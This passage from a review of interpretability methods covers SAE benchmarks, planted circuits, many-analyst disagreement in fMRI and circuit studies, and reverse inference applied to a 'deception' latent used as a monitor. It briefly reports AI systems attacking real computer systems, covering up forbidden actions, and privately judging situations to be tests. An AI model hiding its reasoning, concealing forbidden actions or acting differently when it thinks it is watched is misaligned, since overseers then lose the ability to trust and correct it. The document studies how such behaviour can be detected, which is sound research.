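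Chanin tested these scores on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. (Korznikov and his co-authors had also used synthetic data, but to test the SAEs themselves.) For each SAE, Chanin matched the latents' directions to those of the true features and used their average similarity as a measure of true quality. A good score should rise with this measure. The table shows the rank correlations between them:

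| Score | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| The same, for features outside the SAEs' expected range | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The third row is a negative control. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin expected them to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Scores for the remaining features should not have reflected quality, but they reflected it more strongly than scores for the features the SAEs were expected to learn.

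Chanin also built a perfect SAE by giving it the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 features. This SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, even at the metric's usual setting of ten latents.

On a real language model, when the test switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as SAE training continued. Taken literally, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Targeted probe perturbation was also noisy. With 50 latents, its average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

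Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, was more trustworthy. The best version used 113 datasets instead of five. But on the synthetic data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy for single features when probed with 16 latents, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore better at identifying a poor SAE than at choosing between good ones.

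Researchers often need to compare similar versions of the same tool. Chanin trained four variants of one sparse autoencoder (SAE) design three times each, with different random seeds. Chanin could confidently distinguish the variants on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE reconstructed activations. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily have reported an improvement that was due to chance.

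The synthetic test could not cover every score. Automatic labelling needs real text, and another test, RAVEL, needs a real language model to intervene on, so neither has been checked against known features.

### Rare latents that disappear when the wording changes

Researchers can also check an SAE without knowing its true features, by changing the input in a way that should leave many of its latents active. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and measured how often latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k latents with the highest scores for each input.

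In SAEs for GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, common latents were stable under paraphrase, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of the recorded activations, often disappeared. Increasing k from 32 to 128 reduced the share of rare latents that survived a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three dictionary sizes. Dictionary size made little difference.

Allowing more active latents makes them less stable because a larger k lets in latents with weaker scores, and many of these scores are close together near the cutoff. A small change in wording can then reorder them. Latents nearest the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

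Over the same range of k, reconstruction became more accurate, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error alone would choose less stable latents. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase. This raised the survival of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

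A paraphrase is a less certain test than a built-in algorithm because some latents respond to a particular word or sentence structure and should switch off when it changes. The survival rate does not distinguish these latents from unreliable ones, so even a perfect SAE might score well below 100%. Comparing survival rates across values of k is more informative than looking at any single rate.

### Do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

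Success on a planted mechanism is useful evidence only if the tool would also work on mechanisms that arise in ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues tested how closely their networks resemble ordinarily trained ones by removing components that ACDC had rejected at different thresholds. In 11 tasks, the effects on accuracy in their networks were closer to those in an ordinarily trained network than the effects in a Tracr network were. Their networks' weights also had a more natural distribution.

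The networks in InterpBench are still unusually tidy. Each performs a single task, so it has too few features for them to overlap much, and training ensures that components outside the circuit have at most a constant effect on that task. In the network for finding indirect objects, each step of the algorithm has its own layer. A large language model performs many tasks with the same components, and some components can take over when others fail. A method could find every circuit in InterpBench and still work poorly on networks with this overlap.

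Synthetic features raise the same problem. When Chanin varied the synthetic data, the spurious correlation removal score's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 at the usual setting. A researcher who tried only one version of the data could have judged the score excellent or useless.

Hidden behaviours are more realistic in one respect, because researchers add them to full language models that have already learned a great deal. Shone and Dunlap found that the extra training reused functions that neurons had acquired earlier, so a planted behaviour need not be an isolated addition. But a behaviour trained briefly and on its own may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually among many others. Investigators can also compare the model with its earlier version more easily when they know where the suspicious training began.

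If every model in a test has a planted behaviour, the test also cannot show how often an investigator would wrongly flag an ordinary model. An agent that always reports something suspicious might do well on such a test. Including some models with no planted behaviour would measure these false alarms, as the resting scans did for fMRI software.

Failure on a planted case is usually more informative than success if the case is easier than the real one in the ways that matter to the method. Chanin's perfect SAE meets this condition, because a score meant to measure quality should rank it first. Failure on a Tracr network is harder to interpret, because most of the network's weights are zero and a method designed for ordinary weights may fail for that reason.

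### From test cases to real models

Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words, on models without a planted secret. It used them to look for safety problems before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed a situation was a test, though it had not said so in its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answers to compare these descriptions with, so they checked them with other methods.

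*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year from fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey wrote that this concern made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Another reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

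## When the same data support several explanations

Even with sound statistics, an investigator may be unable to determine why a model misbehaved. Competent researchers can analyse the same data differently and disagree. Several explanations can also fit every observation equally well, and activity can be reliably linked to behaviour without it being clear what the activity does.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

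Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 research teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The organisers asked them to use their usual methods, correct for the many comparisons involved in searching the whole brain, and report whether each hypothesis was supported, yes or no. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research, and no two used the same sequence of analysis steps.

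| Hypotheses | Teams that answered yes | Chance that two random teams disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 21% to 37% | 34% to 47% |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6% | 11% |

On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where complete disagreement would be 50%.

The teams' maps were more alike before thresholding. The correlation between two teams' maps averaged 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis, and 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps. After thresholding, some maps had no active voxels and others had tens of thousands. Among the voxels that any team had found active, the typical overlap between two teams was at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

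A threshold can turn a small difference into opposite answers. If two teams calculate test statistics of 3.2 and 3.0 for the same region and both require 3.1, one reports activity and the other does not. But the answers varied about as much when the organisers applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, so different thresholds were not the main problem. The best predictor of a positive answer was the smoothness of the final map, which ranged from 2.5 to 21 mm. Smoothness depended partly on how much smoothing a team had chosen, but also on other steps, such as how the team modelled head movement.

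Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others. Four of these teams had used models that did not properly separate the response to a larger gain from the response to the task as a whole.

The organisers also combined the maps statistically, allowing for the fact that they all came from the same scans. The combined maps supported hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6. Most teams had answered no to three of these, so a vote among the teams would have missed effects that the combined maps supported. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops methods for combining maps in this way and applies them to maps from 55 of the teams. It assumes that every analysis is correct, however, and averaging the maps will not remove a mistake that many teams make.

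Experts overestimated how many teams would find an effect. Before the results were public, researchers bet money on what they would be. Those who had not analysed the data expected an average of 69% of teams to report an effect, and those who had analysed it expected 60%. The true average was between 25% and 30%.

The study cannot show exactly which choices mattered, because each team made many at once. Researchers can find out by running every combination of choices. For this purpose, *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides the results of 24 typical analyses of scans from 1,080 people.

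### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did something similar for circuits, using GPT-2 small and the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to find the circuit, disable a connection, corrupt the prompt and score the result, and took every option from published work. One of the seven methods for finding the circuit crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the rule for choosing its size.

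The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, so Mahale wrote a program that turned each circuit into a short statement for this documentation. Each statement described which part of the network contained most of the circuit and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a widely spread circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small circuit mostly in the late layers.

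The brain-imaging teams could answer only yes or no, while Mahale's program produced nine different statements, so the 73.2% is not directly comparable with the teams' disagreement. With nine statements, as many as 89% of pairs could have disagreed. For a simpler statement with only two versions, 39.5% of pairs disagreed, which is within the range for the brain-imaging teams.

Much of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still differed in which layers mattered most. Randomly chosen circuits differed more often, in 38.2% of pairs, so the methods had found some real structure.

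The 73.2% figure probably exaggerates how often careful analysts would disagree. Analysts don't choose settings at random, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Circuits of that size gave the right answer about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing between the two names in the sentence, and an analyst who checked one would reject it. The figure therefore includes failures to find a working explanation as well as disagreements between working ones. The study also covered only one model and one task.

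Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when only the examples change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on three standard tasks. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with some repeated and about 37% left out each time. They used each new dataset to search for the circuit again.

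They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average across the models and tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections with this overlap share about 72. The overlap was higher, about 0.79, when they generated new examples or reworded the prompts. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

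Part of the instability comes from the network. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects of GPT-2's connections exactly, a typical connection's effect varied between inputs by about half its average size. With the fast approximations that most researchers use, the variation was larger than the average. Researchers identify a circuit by averaging these noisy scores and keeping the connections that score highest, so a slight change can move many connections across the cutoff, as it can with voxels in a brain map.

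Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed had even larger effects. In one task, the Llama model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of seven combinations of settings produced circuits that scored about equally well, matching the full model's answers on about 80% of examples, yet one of these six had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. On the indirect-object task, each of the seven circuits failed to match the model on at least 69% of examples, so the differences between them are not evidence that several good explanations exist.

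### When more data cannot decide

Larger samples reduce instability due to chance, but they do not help distinguish between two explanations that predict the same result for every possible input. An explanation is identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely.

Suppose a network reports whether a light is on. Units A and B are each 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off, and the network outputs "on" if at least one of them is 1. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces this behaviour might disable B and find that A alone gives the right answer every time. Another might disable A and find the same for B. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and no amount of further data will favour one over the other.

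Neither circuit fully explains the network, which uses both units. The researchers could discover this by disabling each unit alone and then both together, because only disabling both would change the output. Whether researchers can identify a single explanation depends on the test they use, and a different test may distinguish explanations that the first could not.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several algorithms for this checks that at least one input is true, but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

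The researchers tried the two main strategies for explaining a network. Using one of them, which is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of each. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activity can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who treats 1 and 2 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes "or", while one who treats only 2 as "true" will conclude that it computes "and".

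The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. The researcher uses activation patching to replace the activity that supposedly represents a variable with activity from another run. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, the algorithm counts as a match. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for "exclusive or" in the same network, and each matched perfectly in several places.

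The researchers chose tiny networks so that they could list all the candidate explanations. They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that works may be enough for predicting or controlling a network, but understanding how the network reaches its answer requires stricter tests, or several different kinds of test that the explanation must pass together.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

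Whether researchers find an algorithm's variables in a network depends on which functions they can use to read them from its activity. Most researchers allow only linear functions, such as a weighted sum of the neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

The proof's two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that each layer's activity could take values that lead to any of the possible outputs. Under the first assumption, the activity always identifies the input, so a flexible enough function can work out the input and calculate the algorithm's variable from it, even if the network never calculated that variable. The second ensures that, for any output the algorithm predicts, some pattern of activity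 produces it. The researcher's function does the computation, much as a probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise random labels for words.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. With a flexible function, they matched the algorithm for finding indirect objects to language models with random weights and reached 100% accuracy on the swapping test. They also matched it to the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training went on, simpler functions were enough to make the match. Researchers can therefore learn something about a network from how complex the function has to be, even when the accuracy of the match is uninformative.

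Allowing only linear functions avoids this result, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. The swapping test cannot confirm that assumption, and researchers have found concepts that some networks seem to store in other ways. Linear functions also do not guarantee a unique answer. In the example of the light, units A and B are both good linear readings of the same variable.

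### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can have different connections and still work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the first sequence again. The model had to copy the next word from the first sequence. The researchers grouped words by how common they were in the training data and searched for circuits separately for each group, finding 75 in total.

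In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different groups of words came from the search, although the circuits looked specialised. Circuits for different groups had an average overlap of 0.37, but two searches with different samples of words from the same group had an overlap of only 0.39. When the researchers tested the circuits on new samples from the same group, the circuits did about as well as before. Connections found for only one group also improved performance on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model.

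To check whether the test could detect different mechanisms, the researchers ran it on a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers on two rules, with the first token determining whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the networks, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and disabling the other main components in those layers damaged only the use of the table. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and were interchangeable, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

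Mahale argued that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable, because they tended to succeed on different examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two circuits that are each right on 95% of examples, with unrelated errors, have a kappa of zero even though they agree on about 90% of examples. Mahale's largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples, so they could share a mechanism and differ only in their errors. The smallest circuits were mostly guessing, so their disagreement is little evidence about their mechanisms.

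Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly used one method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. The copying task Bayat Makou and colleagues used needs only one rule, so their results cannot show that different circuits always share a mechanism, or that any individual circuit is unique. The results do suggest that researchers should repeat the search and keep the connections that recur. In all but the smallest model, a circuit made of connections found for at least three of the five groups of words did about as well as a full circuit.

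A lenient test can hide how incomplete a circuit is. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every output of any component in it, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five groups, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those connections.

Circuits can also look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two networks trained to write steps of formal proofs, one with three quarters of its weights fixed at zero. They listed the ten most important of the 1,024 attention heads in each network. The lists had an overlap of 0.67, equivalent to eight heads in common. But many heads had equal importance scores, and the software broke ties using a fixed order of heads that was the same for both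 networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two methods to six tasks in five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. From the overlaps alone, a reader might conclude that a model uses the same mechanism for arithmetic and science questions, but also that it uses two different mechanisms for arithmetic.

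### From activity to mental process

Even a stable, unique finding about where activity occurs does not show what the activity is for. Brain-imaging researchers often see activity in a region and conclude that people were using the mental process associated with it. For example, if Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe linked to language, is active while people solve a puzzle, a researcher might conclude that they were talking themselves through it. This is called reverse inference because the experiments that linked the region to language worked in the other direction, by having people use language and finding that the region was active.

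Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to calculate how strong such an inference is:

P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) / P(active)

He took the numbers from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results:

| | Broca's area active | Not active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 19.1% |
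| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 8.5% |

If the probability of language was 50% before the scan, seeing the activity raises it to 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or about 69%. The activity is therefore fairly weak evidence of language, because it is only 2.3 times as common in language comparisons as in others. The result also depends on the starting probability. If we start from 27%, the share of language comparisons in the database, the probability rises to 45%.

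Poldrack's figures depend on which experiments researchers had published and how they had classified them. A different region or a more specific mental process could give a stronger inference. The strength of the inference depends most on how selective the region is, meaning how rarely it is active when the process is absent.

### A latent labelled "deception"

The same calculation applies to a latent of a sparse autoencoder that researchers have labelled "deception" because of the texts that activate it. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the latent is active in 90% of responses in which a model deceives the user and in 2% of honest ones. The researchers test it on equal numbers of each, and then use it to monitor a model that deceives users in one response out of 1,000:

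| Invented example | Deceptive responses with latent active | Honest responses with latent active | Chance that an active latent means deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 1,000 responses of each kind | 900 | 20 | 98% |
| 100,000 responses in ordinary use | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The latent is equally selective in both cases, and far more selective than Broca's area is for language. Inferring deception from an active latent fails in ordinary use because deception is rare there. For an active latent to indicate deception even half the time, it could be active in at most about 0.09% of honest responses.

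A monitor with these error rates could still help investigators choose which responses to examine more closely. It narrows 100,000 responses to about 2,100, including 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. But investigators could not treat activity in the latent as proof that the model had lied.

Interpretability researchers can estimate selectivity much better than Poldrack could, because they can record the latent's activations on millions of ordinary texts. Finding deceptive responses to test it on is harder, because they may know that a statement is false without knowing whether the model represented it as false.

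The label may also be wrong. A latent that is active when a model deceives someone might also be active when it summarises a spy novel, explains a card trick or warns a user about fraud. It would then represent deception as a topic, not the model's own intention to deceive. Researchers would need honest texts about deception to discover this, because more examples of lies and ordinary conversations would not reveal it. Liga and colleagues similarly needed judgments about manners and prudence to discover that their "moral" heads were not specific to morality.

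### What changing the activity adds

Researchers can also change the latent's activity. If the model lies more often when they raise it and less often when they lower it, they have evidence that the activity affects lying and does not merely accompany it. They still do not know how, because a latent that makes the model write fiction or agree with the user might also make it say more false things. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to check what else changes, such as whether the model starts to tell stories or flatter people when lying would make no sense.

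Li and Subramani found that interventions on circuits often lack this kind of selectivity. With one of their two methods, disabling the attention heads and larger blocks in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. The circuits were necessary, but largely because they contained components necessary for every task. When they built circuits from individual neurons instead, the difference was 29.4 points, but the circuits varied much more from one example to the next. On average, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a single example's circuit, compared with 89% for the larger components.

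Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input, as Hu and colleagues warned. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2's inputs and found that different amounts of noise led to different circuits. Sheng and Fu point out that, in the indirect-object task, the heads that seem necessary when the two names are swapped can differ from those that seem necessary when the sentence is reworded. These experiments test different things, so both results can be right.

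An intervention can even succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this happens when researchers swap activity along a single direction. Suppose a network receives a number x and has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x and comes entirely from h₃. The unit h₁ follows the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

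Now suppose a researcher tests the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. While the network runs on x = 1, the researcher replaces its activity along this direction with the activity from a run on x = 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the swap splits this difference equally between the two units, so the hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction carried the number, but only because the swap uses the information in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is never active in ordinary use.

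The researcher can expose the error by swapping only the part of the direction that affects the output. That part, h₂, is zero in both runs, so the swap changes nothing. Makelov and his co-authors found the same effect in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in 2024 that some explanations most researchers would accept also count as illusions under this definition. The definition may therefore be too broad, but the conclusion that the direction normally carries the number is still false in the three-unit network.

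Interventions can also make an important component look unimportant, because other parts of the network may make up for its loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and earlier work had found backup attention heads in the indirect-object circuit (both cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues). If a head normally adds 3 units to the score of the right answer, and a backup head adds 2 when the first is disabled, disabling the first lowers the score by only 1.

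Unlike the two units in the light example, which were always active, a backup head may do almost nothing until the researcher intervenes, so recordings of the intact network will not reveal it. Researchers can measure the first head's direct contribution by disabling it while holding all later components at their original activity. In this example, the score would then fall by the full 3 units. Disabling both heads together would show how much the network depends on having at least one of them. The small drop from disabling only the first head and letting later components respond measures how well the network copes without it.
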